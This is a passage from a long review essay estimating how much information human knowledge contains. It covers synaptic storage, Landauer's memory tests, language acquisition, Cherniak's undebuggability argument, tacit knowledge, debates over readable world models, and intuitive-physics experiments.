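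The largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted the distinct sizes in this range using a threshold from research on perception, by which two sizes are distinct if an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time. With 8.3% variation, neighbouring sizes must be about 17% apart. The number of 17% steps in a sixtyfold range is log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26, and choosing one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues developed another way to do the calculation and found 24 distinct sizes in the same part of the hippocampus.

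These figures show how many sizes a synapse can have, but not whether its size represents anything the animal has learned. The method depends on pairs of synapses that have the same size, so each pair holds about 4.7 bits in total rather than 9.4. The 4.7 figure also assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common. Most synapses are small, so the average information per synapse is lower.

A synapse's setting is also hard to read. Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so a single signal reveals little about a synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that the precision they saw requires averaging over six seconds to more than twenty minutes of activity, depending on how often the fibre fires and how reliable the synapse is. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) makes the general point that a brain can use only the information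 its neurons can retrieve through their firing, even though an observer with direct access to every synapse could read all the settings.

Measuring knowledge in synapses would require comparing them with the experience that shaped them. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), neuroscientists have a well-established theory for the information in neurons' firing but none for the information in their connections. The paper develops one for a simple model network, based on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the connections reduces uncertainty about the data the network stored. Nobody can yet calculate this for a brain, because there is no record of everything its owner experienced.

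Published estimates of how much the brain's synapses could store vary because both the number of synapses and the information each one holds are uncertain. The total is just over a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) if 10¹³ synapses hold one bit each, and a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) if 10¹⁵ hold a byte each. A middling 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each would hold about 118 terabytes. AI Impacts favours 10 to 100 terabytes, but only because a journalist reported that most computational neuroscientists hold this view. Its own count of synapses, at a byte each, would give 180 to 320 terabytes. The same journalist found guesses from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes.

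Some accounts also overstated the 2015 finding, such as the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*. Bartol's team found about ten times as many synapse sizes as neuroscientists expected, but going from 3 sizes to 30 raises a synapse's capacity only about threefold, from 1.6 bits to 4.9. Storing a petabyte would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each, more than the highest count in Merkle's range.

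*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the storage needed for a complete map of the synapses. The simplest of its three formats records only which neurons and terminals each synapse joins, and the others add positions and sizes. By Zador's figure, identifying one neuron takes 37 bits, far more than the 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength. An exact copy of a brain might therefore need more bits for the wiring than for the synapse strengths, unless short rules could generate most of the wiring.

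### Landauer's two bits per second

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used test results rather than the brain's hardware to estimate functional memory, the amount of learned information that people show they have kept. As Merkle explains, Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. Landauer compared the scores with those of people who had not seen the material to remove the effect of good guessing, then divided what was left by the study time to get a rate in bits per second.

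In one experiment, people guessed the missing words in a prose passage. Those who had never seen the passage got 48% right, and those who had read all of it beforehand got 63%. Landauer took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the amount remembered per word. At the readers' measured reading speed, this was 1.2 bits per second. The rate for pictures was 2.3 bits per second, and other materials gave similar rates, so Landauer settled on about 2 bits per second.

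Seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds. At 2 bits per second, a person who forgot nothing would collect 3 billion bits. Landauer also roughly estimated that each second people forget about a billionth of what they have stored. At these rates, the store can never exceed 2 billion bits, because at that size a person would forget 2 bits per second, as fast as they gained them. After seventy years it would hold about 1.5 billion. Landauer's various methods all gave totals of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, and listing the genome would take several times as much space.

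Smith thinks Landauer converted test scores into bits incorrectly. Landauer had reasoned that if people can guess half the missing words in a text, each word carries about one bit. But if half the words were obvious and each of the others could be any of 64 equally likely words, a reader would still guess about half the words, although the average uncertainty would be 3 bits per word. Experiments in which people bet money on the next letter of a text measure its predictability better, and Smith used them to raise Landauer's total to about 10¹⁰ bits. Smith's correction is a crude rescaling of the old results, not a new experiment.

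Lawrence Hunter's critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), opens by calling Landauer's estimate "deeply flawed". Landauer replied the same year with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. If the estimate covers only what people remember, it doesn't conflict with the far larger figures for synapses, and it doesn't limit what people could remember if they tried harder.

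Functional memory also differs from description length. Rajan Mahadevan once recited 31,811 digits of π from memory. At 3.32 bits per digit, that is about 106,000 bits of functional memory, because he had to learn the digits one after another. Yet a short program can print them all. Hidden rules like this could make the shortest description of a person's knowledge much shorter than the person's functional memory, but there is no evidence that such rules generate most of what people learn, such as names and faces.

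### Thousands of pictures

Picture memory seems at first to require a much larger total than Landauer's. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. The students then saw 160 pairs of photographs, each with one old and one new, and had to choose the old one. On average they chose wrongly in 27 pairs, or 17%. Someone who has forgotten a picture will still guess correctly half the time, so Standing assumed one lucky guess for every error. By this estimate, the students remembered about two-thirds of the pictures, or 6,600.

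Standing found no limit to the number of pictures people could remember. As people were shown more pictures, the proportion they remembered fell slowly enough that the total kept growing. For especially striking pictures, Standing extrapolated that a person shown a million would remember 731,400. Standing showed people at most 1,000 striking pictures, so this figure is a guess about a set a thousand times larger, which would take more than three months of waking time to view.

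The number of pictures is also a poor guide to the number of bits. Standing chose the new pictures at random, so someone who remembered only "a dog" or "a wedding" would usually have got the answer right. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) used harder tests. Their 14 participants looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. They then had to pick the object they had seen over a different kind of object, another object of the same kind, or the same object in a different state or position. They chose correctly in 92%, 88% and 87% of cases respectively. They hadn't known which objects would come up or what the alternatives would be, so they could not have memorised only the detail that mattered.

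To convert these scores into bits, Brady and colleagues used a model of Landauer's in which memory gives each picture a random code. Mistakes happen when a new picture has the same code as one already seen. With about 14,300 possible codes, or 13.8 bits per picture, a new picture will match an old code about 16% of the time after 2,500 pictures. The person then has to guess and is wrong half the time, which produces the observed error rate of 8%. Brady and colleagues added 2 bits for telling apart objects of the same kind and 2 more for the object's state, for a total of 17.8 bits per picture.

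For all 2,500 objects, this comes to about 44,500 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes. Averaged over the whole session, that is 2.2 bits per second, close to Landauer's rate. The agreement is limited evidence, because both calculations use the same model of random codes. Brady and colleagues warn that the bits in the model work like addresses and don't measure the visual detail in a memory. Every harder test that people pass raises the figure, so picture experiments set a minimum for functional memory.

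A few people seem to remember far more. A teacher known as "Elizabeth" reportedly looked at a million random dots with one eye and, four hours later, saw a shape in depth by combining her memory of them with a second pattern shown to the other eye. Smith calculates that storing a lifetime of such images would require 10¹³ bits. But this assumes she kept every image permanently, and Smith concedes that remembering 1% of the dots might have been enough to make out the simple shapes in the test.

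### What it takes to know a language

Language is easier to divide into parts than general memory is. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate how much of the language an English speaker has learned by age 18. For each part of the language, they compare the number of possibilities before and after learning and express the reduction in bits.

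Mollica and Piantadosi assume about 50 distinct speech sounds at 15 bits each, or 750 bits in total. A vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, at 10 bits for the sound of each, adds 400,000 bits. People also know roughly how common words are. When 251 participants had to pick the more common of two words, they were right 77% of the time. The researchers interpret this as knowledge of about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word, or 80,000 bits in all. Word meanings account for 12 million bits, and syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, for only 697 bits. The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million.

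The syntax estimate is based on 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the main constructions of English. A three-word sentence such as "Bill met John" can be grouped in two ways, with "met" joined to either "Bill" or "John", so specifying the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so it takes 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences is 697 bits, less than the meanings of three words take in the same estimate. But this is the information needed to group those particular sentences correctly, and a program that could parse any English sentence would probably be much longer. The total also leaves out much that a speaker has to learn about individual words, such as that one can "give the library a book" but not "donate the library a book".

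Word meaning makes up most of the total. The estimate treats each meaning as a small region in a space with many dimensions, and learning a word narrows its meaning from the whole space to that region. Mollica and Piantadosi use distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations, to estimate that this takes between half a bit and 2 bits per dimension. They choose 1 bit and 300 dimensions, so 40,000 words take 40,000 × 300 × 1 = 12 million bits. The 300 dimensions come from a 1997 statistical model of word use by Landauer and Susan Dumais, but other research suggests anything from 100 to 500.

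The total is proportional to the number of dimensions. Word meanings would take 2 million bits with 100 dimensions at half a bit each, and 40 million with 500 dimensions at 2 bits each. The formula also seems to contain a slip. If *R* and *r* are the standard deviations before and after learning, uncertainty falls by log₂(*R*/*r*) per dimension, not the ½ log₂(*R*/*r*) in the paper, so all these estimates for meaning should be twice as large. Syntax would still be the smaller part, because even with 10 dimensions at half a bit each, word meanings would take 200,000 bits.

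A more basic objection is that the number of dimensions covers only part of what a speaker knows about meaning. The blog post *How much information is in a language?* points out that the estimate includes each word's position along every dimension but not the dimensions themselves. Someone who places "bachelor" at "adult" and "not married" must already know what adulthood and marriage are. That knowledge may take far more than 300 bits, although many words can share it.

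The lower limit for word meaning doesn't use dimensions, but it has a similar weakness. Mollica and Piantadosi imagine a child born with 40,000 concepts, who only has to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! ways to match them (40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1), so finding the right one takes log₂(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits. According to the blog post, many concepts wouldn't exist without language, and children could hardly have them in advance.

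Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out conversational conventions, tone of voice, the accents of particular speakers, and which words usually occur together. Their estimate is best taken as a minimum for the parts of language they describe. Learning 12.5 million bits in 18 years means learning about 1,900 bits a day, or one bit every 30 waking seconds. Landauer estimated that people remember things about 60 times as fast, so language in this narrow sense would make up about 1% of functional memory.

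### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people's actions also carry little information, about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 10 keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, whereas it would carry five or more if a keyboard's dozens of keys were all equally likely. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other tasks, including speech and video games, but they estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second. The New York Times (2024) compared the 10 bits per second with the 262 million of a typical American home internet connection.

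Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out the nervous system's constant control of the body. Someone who stumbles while talking makes many rapid adjustments to stay upright, none of which appears in a transcript of the conversation. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore applies to deliberate choices in tasks an experimenter can score.

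At this rate, a record of everything a person deliberately did in seventy years would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 2 gigabytes. A description of the person's mind could be larger, because it would also have to cover what they would have done in situations that never came up, such as how they would have answered questions nobody asked. Most of a large store of knowledge could go unused for a lifetime and still be part of the mind.

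### The gap between memory and hardware

| What someone counted | Bits | Bytes | What the number bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 megabytes | Upper limit on what DNA passes on |
| Smith's blueprint for human intelligence | 5 × 10⁴ to 7 × 10⁵ | 6 to 81 kilobytes | Rough estimate of what is specifically human, given a chimpanzee |
| Zador's list of 10¹⁴ connections | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 terabytes | Length of a wiring list made without using any rules |
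| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6 to 590 terabytes | Hardware capacity, counting only synapse strength |
| Landauer's lifetime total | 10⁹ (10¹⁰ after Smith's correction) | 125 megabytes (1.25 gigabytes) | Functional memory for the kinds of material tested |
| Brady and colleagues' 2,500 objects | 4.5 × 10⁴ | 5.6 kilobytes | Minimum remembered from one session |
| Mollica and Piantadosi's English speaker | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.6 megabytes | Rough minimum for one language |
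| Zheng and Meister's rate over 70 years | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 gigabytes | Record of deliberate behaviour, not memory |

Even if each of the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses held only one bit, together they could store 200,000 times Landauer's figure for functional memory. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the ratio would be nearly a million. Smith's correction reduces both ratios by a factor of ten, to 20,000 and nearly 100,000.

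Redundancy is surely part of the explanation. Neurons die and synapses fail, so a memory that has to last for decades cannot depend on a single synapse. Associative networks also use their connections inefficiently. In a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory in which part of a pattern brings back the whole, each connection can reliably store only about 0.14 bits. At that rate, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would store 2.8 × 10¹³ bits, still 28,000 times Landauer's total. Trained language models do better, storing a few bits per parameter. Redundancy could account for the whole gap only if the brain were much less efficient than both kinds of network.

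Another possibility is that memory tests miss most of what people learn. As Merkle notes, Landauer did not measure how much a person learns in order to ride a bicycle. Tests of remembered words or pictures also don't measure how a person's visual system has adapted to the faces and objects around them. Filling 2 × 10¹⁴ bits in seventy years would take about 136,000 bits per waking second. That is far more than Landauer's 2 bits per second, but less than 5% of the 3 million that Smith assumes the eyes take in, so the input is large enough. Nobody knows how much of it leaves a lasting and useful trace, because there is no test that converts a skill such as balance into bits.

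Landauer suggested that the spare hardware might make human recall so flexible and creative. A telephone directory sorted by name is almost useless for finding out who has a particular number, but a second copy sorted by number solves that problem. The second copy takes up as much paper as the first but contains no new facts, and a short sorting program could produce it from the original. A brain that could reach the same fact from a smell, a rhyme or a half-remembered face might need to store its facts in many such arrangements.

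These explanations imply different lengths for a description of a mind. Spare copies and extra indexes take up synapses but add almost nothing to the shortest program that reproduces what the person knows. If they explain the gap, that program could be closer to Landauer's 10⁹ bits than to the hardware's 10¹⁴ or more. Skills and perceptual learning would make the program longer, unless short rules could generate them, as a small network generated the wiring for recognising digits.

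## How much of what people know can be read or stated

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) that if somebody wrote a program that reproduced everything a person knows, nobody else could find out whether it was the right program. Many cognitive scientists at the time thought of the mind as software, a body of rules and symbols running on the brain. Cherniak asked how big this software would have to be and what programmers' experience with big programs implied about it.

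### Three million items

Cherniak counted items instead of bits. An item could be a word, a fact, a remembered event or a familiar pattern.

| Kind of item | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100,000 | A good reader's vocabulary of about 50,000 words, plus as many concepts |
| Encyclopedia | 100,000 | General facts and common sense, with as many entries as the dictionary |
| Episodes | 2,000,000 | One memory per waking minute for seventy years, less the nine in ten that people forget |
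| Goals | 100,000 | Same size as the encyclopedia |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 | Written characters, chess positions, faces, streets |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 | Same as vision |
| Patterns of movement | 200,000 | Same as vision |

The total is 2.9 million, which Cherniak rounded to 3 million. The figure for vision has some support, since a well-read person can learn 50,000 Chinese characters and chess experts seem to know about 30,000 arrangements of pieces. For goals, movement and the other senses, Cherniak reused figures from other rows. Episodes make up more than two-thirds of the total, so the total depends heavily on the guess about forgetting. If people forget 99 minutes in 100 instead of nine in ten, it drops to about 1.1 million. Cherniak claimed only that the true number might lie between 1 and 10 million.

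To check that so many items would fit in a brain, Cherniak estimated how much the cerebral cortex, its outer layer, could store. The cortex has a volume of about half a litre and contains 10 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10¹³ synapses in total. Cherniak supposed that a fifth of these store knowledge. Divided among 10 million items, the top of the range, they provide a million synapses per item; with 3 million items, each would get more than 3 million. At one bit per synapse, a million synapses can hold about 60 typed pages.

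This check is easy to pass. Cherniak would have rejected the count only if each item had fewer than about 24 synapses, because giving each of 10 million items its own number takes 24 bits per item. By that standard the cortex has room for more than 200 billion items. The check rules out a mind as large as the Library of Congress, but it gives no reason to prefer a count of 3 million items over 300 million.

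Sixty pages is also the space available for each item, not the amount people store. If Landauer's lifetime total of 10⁹ bits is right, 3 million items would average about 330 bits each, or some 40 typed characters. The difference affects Cherniak's main comparison, which is between the mind's program and the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American scheme to shoot down nuclear missiles. Estimates for that software ran to 10 million lines of code. Cherniak put the mind's program at 100 times that length or more, which would follow from 10 million items of 100 lines each. But if a line takes about 400 bits, the missile software comes to 4 × 10⁹ bits, four times Landauer's total. The mind's program may still be longer, since Landauer's tests left out most skills, but Cherniak's inventory isn't enough to establish that.

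### Why nobody could verify the program

Cherniak's argument concerned errors as well as length. Studies of commercial software had found about one error in every 100 statements, even after proper testing. At that rate, 10 million lines would contain 100,000 errors. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program is correct. But David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an advisory panel on the missile software, had seen such proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. A proof for a very long program would be so long that it would probably contain mistakes too.

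The mind's program would also branch. Engineers can test a blank disk by sampling it, because a fault in one spot doesn't affect the rest. In a program, each state can lead to many others, and a fault can spread along any of these paths. Beliefs are similarly connected, since giving up one may require changing others. To show how fast the combinations multiply, Cherniak imagined a computer that tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent by trying every combination of true and false, each in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, it still would not have finished testing 140 independent beliefs.

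People don't reason like this. Cherniak concluded that they must rely on quick methods that sometimes give wrong answers, which also makes a model of them harder to check. Testers can check a perfectly logical program against the rules of logic, but a correct model of a person has to make the same mistakes as the person in the same situations. Nobody can try every situation, so testers would have to pick a sample of those that matter, and which ones matter depends on people's goals and needs.

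Finally, Cherniak expected the program to be irregular, a patchwork of special-purpose procedures. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor hoped instead to explain the mind with a few elegant principles, as physicists explain the motion of the planets. A patchwork cannot be verified by checking a few general principles. Cherniak wrote that even if Martians gave people the correct program for the mind, nobody might be able to establish that it was correct. People might still work out its overall plan, and any small parts that separated cleanly from the rest.

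### Whether the contents compress

Cherniak doubted that the brain encodes a person's knowledge as economically as the genome specifies the brain's wiring. A short genetic instruction can connect each point on the retina to a matching point in the visual cortex, because the same layout repeats across the surface. It is much harder to imagine a short instruction for a set of concepts that includes "telephone" and "bachelor", which come from human affairs and whose boundaries don't follow any regularity in the brain's anatomy. Beliefs also vary enormously between people, while the cortex repeats similar columns of cells, a contrast Cherniak likened to that between geography and geometry.

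This is a good reason to think that genes cannot specify what people know, but a weaker reason to think that knowledge has no other short description. Concepts that look arbitrary to an anatomist may be closely related. "Bachelor", for example, takes only a few words to define for someone who already has the concepts of a man and of marriage. Two people may hold different beliefs because they applied the same short learning rule to different experiences. Cherniak was probably right that much of what people learn from those experiences resembles geography, but the argument gives no estimate of how much.

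Cherniak also conceded that a program with a much simpler structure might produce the full range of human-level intelligent behaviour, though it would not describe a human mind. His argument therefore sets no minimum length for an intelligent machine's program.

### After programmers stopped writing the knowledge

Developers now train large neural networks on text and other data, and the networks acquire broad knowledge that nobody entered by hand. Errors per line of code therefore no longer limit how much knowledge people can put into a machine. In 1988 it was natural to assume that people would have to write human knowledge into a program themselves. The Cyc project, which set out to enter common sense by hand, expected to take 300 programmer-years.

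Cherniak's account of mathematical proof is also out of date. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of nearly 9,000 lines, was correct, and proof-checking software has removed most of the worry about mistakes in long proofs. But every such proof needs an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. No such statement exists for a person, and training a network doesn't supply one. Testers still have to choose a sample of situations and hope the network behaves similarly in the others.

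Cherniak expected neural networks to make evaluation harder, and joked in a footnote about a future in which AI's practical successes grow while people understand less of how the software works. That has turned out to be a fair description. Cherniak treated vast size as a main cause of the difficulty, but ARC's network has only 432 parameters and is still hard to understand.

### What people can explain about everyday objects

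In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study on the same subject, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

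People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence does not fully explain it, because people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) extended the research to children from kindergarten to fourth grade.

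One possible cause is that the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a loudspeaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people rating their understanding of a device similarly judge how well they can operate it, when the researcher wants to know about its parts. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, adds that people may count knowledge they could easily look up as their own.

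Ratings, however, are only people's opinions of what they know. Rebecca Lawson measured the knowledge itself in *The science of cycology* (2006) by giving people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They then chose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that nobody would fail just by drawing badly. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle.

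| Group | People | At least one mistake in the drawing | At least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling enthusiasts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The most common mistake in the drawings was to run the chain round both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. Other people joined the frame to both wheels in a way that made steering impossible. The hint about function didn't help. The group given the hint made more errors, but Lawson attributes most of the increase to its larger share of women, since among non-experts men made about a third as many mistakes as women. Differences in cycling experience did not fully explain the gap between men and women.

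Even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. The first group of non-experts rated their knowledge at 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 afterwards. One participant commented, "I think I know less than I thought." People who rated themselves higher made fewer mistakes, but the correlation was only moderate.

In a popular article also called *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson connects the results to the psychologist Kevin O'Regan's proposal that people use the world as an "outside memory". Someone who can look at a bicycle has little need to remember where its chain goes. Brooks made much the same point about robots. But some people made mistakes even when Lawson showed them a real bicycle during the test, because they did not notice how the chain mattered.

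The findings count against the idea that people carry a detailed causal model of each familiar object. Some psychologists hold that concepts resemble small scientific theories that explain observations through causes. Lawson argues that a strong version of this view cannot be right if most people lack a basic theory of the bicycle. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people have skeletal expectations about how things work, construct explanations from them when needed, and know which other people to rely on for the rest. For example, a person may know that pedalling drives the wheels and that a repair shop can fix a slipping chain.

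If people know less about how things work than they suppose, their minds contain less mechanical knowledge to describe, which makes a short description somewhat more plausible. But they also lack a detailed theory of the bicycle from which their other beliefs about bicycles could follow, so they may have to store more of those beliefs separately. The experiments don't measure which effect is larger. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that professional scientists may not be so different from everyone else, although science succeeds anyway. It would therefore be risky to treat a scientific field's knowledge as a measure of what any one scientist knows.

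### Knowing more than one can tell

Most of Lawson's participants could ride a bicycle, including many who could not draw one. Those who could not draw one had apparently never stored the layout of the chain and frame, but they had stored other knowledge that let them ride, which they would also have had trouble putting into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of a familiar face, which people can recognise among thousands without being able to say how. A witness who cannot describe a suspect's nose may still be able to choose a similar one from a police collection of pictures, so what people can communicate depends partly on how somebody asks.

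In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained how a cyclist stays upright. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle follows a curve, and the resulting centrifugal force pushes the rider back up. For a given angle of lean, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist at 20 kilometres an hour needs a curve only a quarter as sharp as at 10. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it would not teach anyone to ride. A rider also has to judge the lean and the speed, and move the handlebars by the right amount in time.

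Unstated rules are easier to isolate in grammar. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete a sentence that called for the plural. Most said "wugs", with a *z* sound at the end. They had never heard the word, so they could not have memorised its plural. English-speaking adults do the same with any new noun, following a short rule that few of them could state. They add an extra syllable after a hissing sound, as in "buses", an *s* sound after other voiceless consonants, as in "cats", and a *z* sound everywhere else.

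Another psychologist, Arthur Reber, produced tacit knowledge of a new grammar in the laboratory. In experiments published in 1967, people memorised strings of letters without knowing that a small set of rules had generated them. Reber then told them that rules existed and asked them to judge which new strings obeyed them. They did better than chance, though they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar unconsciously. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau disputed this in 1990. They found that people who had studied only the pairs of letters that occurred in the strings did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Reber's participants might have learned only which letters go together, a heuristic rather than the grammar. They might also have been able to report these pairs if he had asked for them instead of the rules.

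Tacit knowledge can be compact. The rule for forming plurals takes up far less space than a list of plurals, whether or not the person using it can state it. Recognising faces probably takes much more space, because knowing one friend's face helps little in recognising another's.

### Whether people can read their own world models

In 2025, AI safety researchers discussed how much of a world model its owner can read. Thane Ruthenis's series *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* opens with a *Research Agenda* for building a world model that people can read and that can solve hard scientific problems. Ruthenis answers the objection that any powerful world model is bound to be a mess by arguing that a readable one already exists, because a human's world model is "symbolically interpretable by the human mind containing it".

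People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so Ruthenis uses chunking to explain how they could read anything so large. A person understands the body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues and tissues in terms of cells, and never has to consider all the cells together. The same method works downwards. To predict how a political crisis will affect a friend's job, someone might consider how it will affect the economy, then how the economy will affect the friend's employer, and ignore every other company. Each step is "locally simple", meaning simple for someone who has already taken the earlier ones.

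Ruthenis infers that the world itself must have this layered structure, or the method would not work so well. Ruthenis then claims that the shortest exact description of the world would have the same structure, because it would avoid repetition by stating whatever several things have in common only once, at a higher level. In the telephone directory with ten prefixes, for example, if each prefix belongs to one district, a program that shortens the list by recording each prefix once also finds the districts. On this argument, a sufficiently good method of compression, applied to enough data about the world, would produce a well-organised world model.

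The result might still be in a code that nobody understands. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure its length in a human-readable programming language such as Python. If an unfamiliar language suits the world better, the program must first define that language in Python, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to proceed by locally simple steps. A neural network would make the definition long, because the program would have to list every parameter separately. Readers could then start from the Python and work forwards. Ruthenis compares the effort to understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook.

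The argument doesn't show that a short program would be readable. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible program produce code that is notoriously hard to follow, because they leave out everything that exists only to help a reader. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes to tidy up the program afterwards. A program made of simple parts can also be hard to understand as a whole, since even a few lines of code can behave in ways that nobody knows how to predict except by running them. No general method can find the shortest program, so a practical method would have to use a longer one, which might have a different structure.

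One reader cited Legg's theorem against the agenda, arguing that a more powerful predictor has to be more complex. Ruthenis answered that complex does not mean disorganised. Wikipedia's description is far too long for anyone to keep in mind, but it is usable because readers retrieve only the article they want. This reply is sound because the theorem constrains length, not legibility, but it also means that Ruthenis's readable world model need not be small. Ruthenis adds that human world models save space by storing concepts in parts and combining them on demand. For example, most people have never thought of a triangular light bulb, but they can imagine one immediately.

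Another commenter disputed the premise that people can read their own world models, citing riding a bicycle, picking things up and typing without looking. If people could read the models behind these skills, they should find it much easier to do the same things with their other hand. If they could read the models behind vision, learning to paint should not take years of practice. Nearly everyone can produce grammatical sentences and notice errors, but they usually need a teacher to explain the rules.

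Ruthenis replied that focusing on these examples obscures how much of their own knowledge people can interpret. People can retrieve concepts such as "cat", "tree" and "grammar", understand what they mean and use them flexibly in reasoning. They do have to reverse-engineer their intuitions and cannot break most concepts down into basic operations. But everything a person consciously knows belongs to a vast structure that the person can interpret, and this includes all of science and technology.

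The reply shows that a mind can make a lot of knowledge available to itself in a form it can reason with, but it doesn't establish the original premise. People can read what they consciously know almost by definition, so the example cannot show that they can also read the rest of their world model. Conscious concepts can also contain less detail than they seem to. Lawson's participants could use the concept of a bicycle flexibly enough to own, ride and talk about one, but many could not put the chain in the right place.

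The commenter's examples show that people cannot discover by introspection how they do much of what they can do. They don't show that this part of the mind is disorderly or even large. The plural rule is orderly and short, and speakers cannot discover it by introspection either. The test with the other hand is weaker evidence than it seems, because a skill may need practice even when a person has a perfect description of it. Polanyi's cyclist, for example, could read the rule for balancing and still fall off.

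The commenter also disputed the example of science. Scientists have to explain their results to one another, so the knowledge that accumulates is mostly what people can state. The steps in a scientist's own thinking are often much harder to explain. A published proof, for example, doesn't usually include how its author knew which steps to try. The commenter mentioned research taste, the ability to sense which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. The commenter agreed that people would learn a great deal from a superhuman world model that they could read as well as they read their own. But so much would be missing that, as a wild guess, a readable version of a future GPT-10 would be only about as useful as GPT-6.

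## Experiments on whether people reason with compact models

People cannot reliably report what they know, so psychologists also infer it from performance. They ask people to predict whether a tower will fall, search a maze, sort objects into categories or recall an event, and compare what people do with the output of computer programs based on rival theories. The experiments on physics and navigation mostly concern the model a person uses at one moment, while those on categories and memory also give evidence about how much a person has to store.

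### Falling blocks

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum's *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013) gave Craik's idea of a small-scale model a modern form by proposing that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. Such software tracks each object's position, shape and mass, uses the laws of motion to calculate where each object will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. Since people see positions only roughly, they would run the simulation several times from slightly different starting points and combine the outcomes.

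In the basic experiment, 13 people looked at 60 computer-drawn towers of ten blocks and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. The program shifted the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, gave the tower a light push, and recorded what share of the blocks fell. Its results had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simulation with exact positions and no push had a correlation of only 0.64. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable. Noisy simulation predicts this mistake, because almost any small error in the blocks' positions makes that tower fall.

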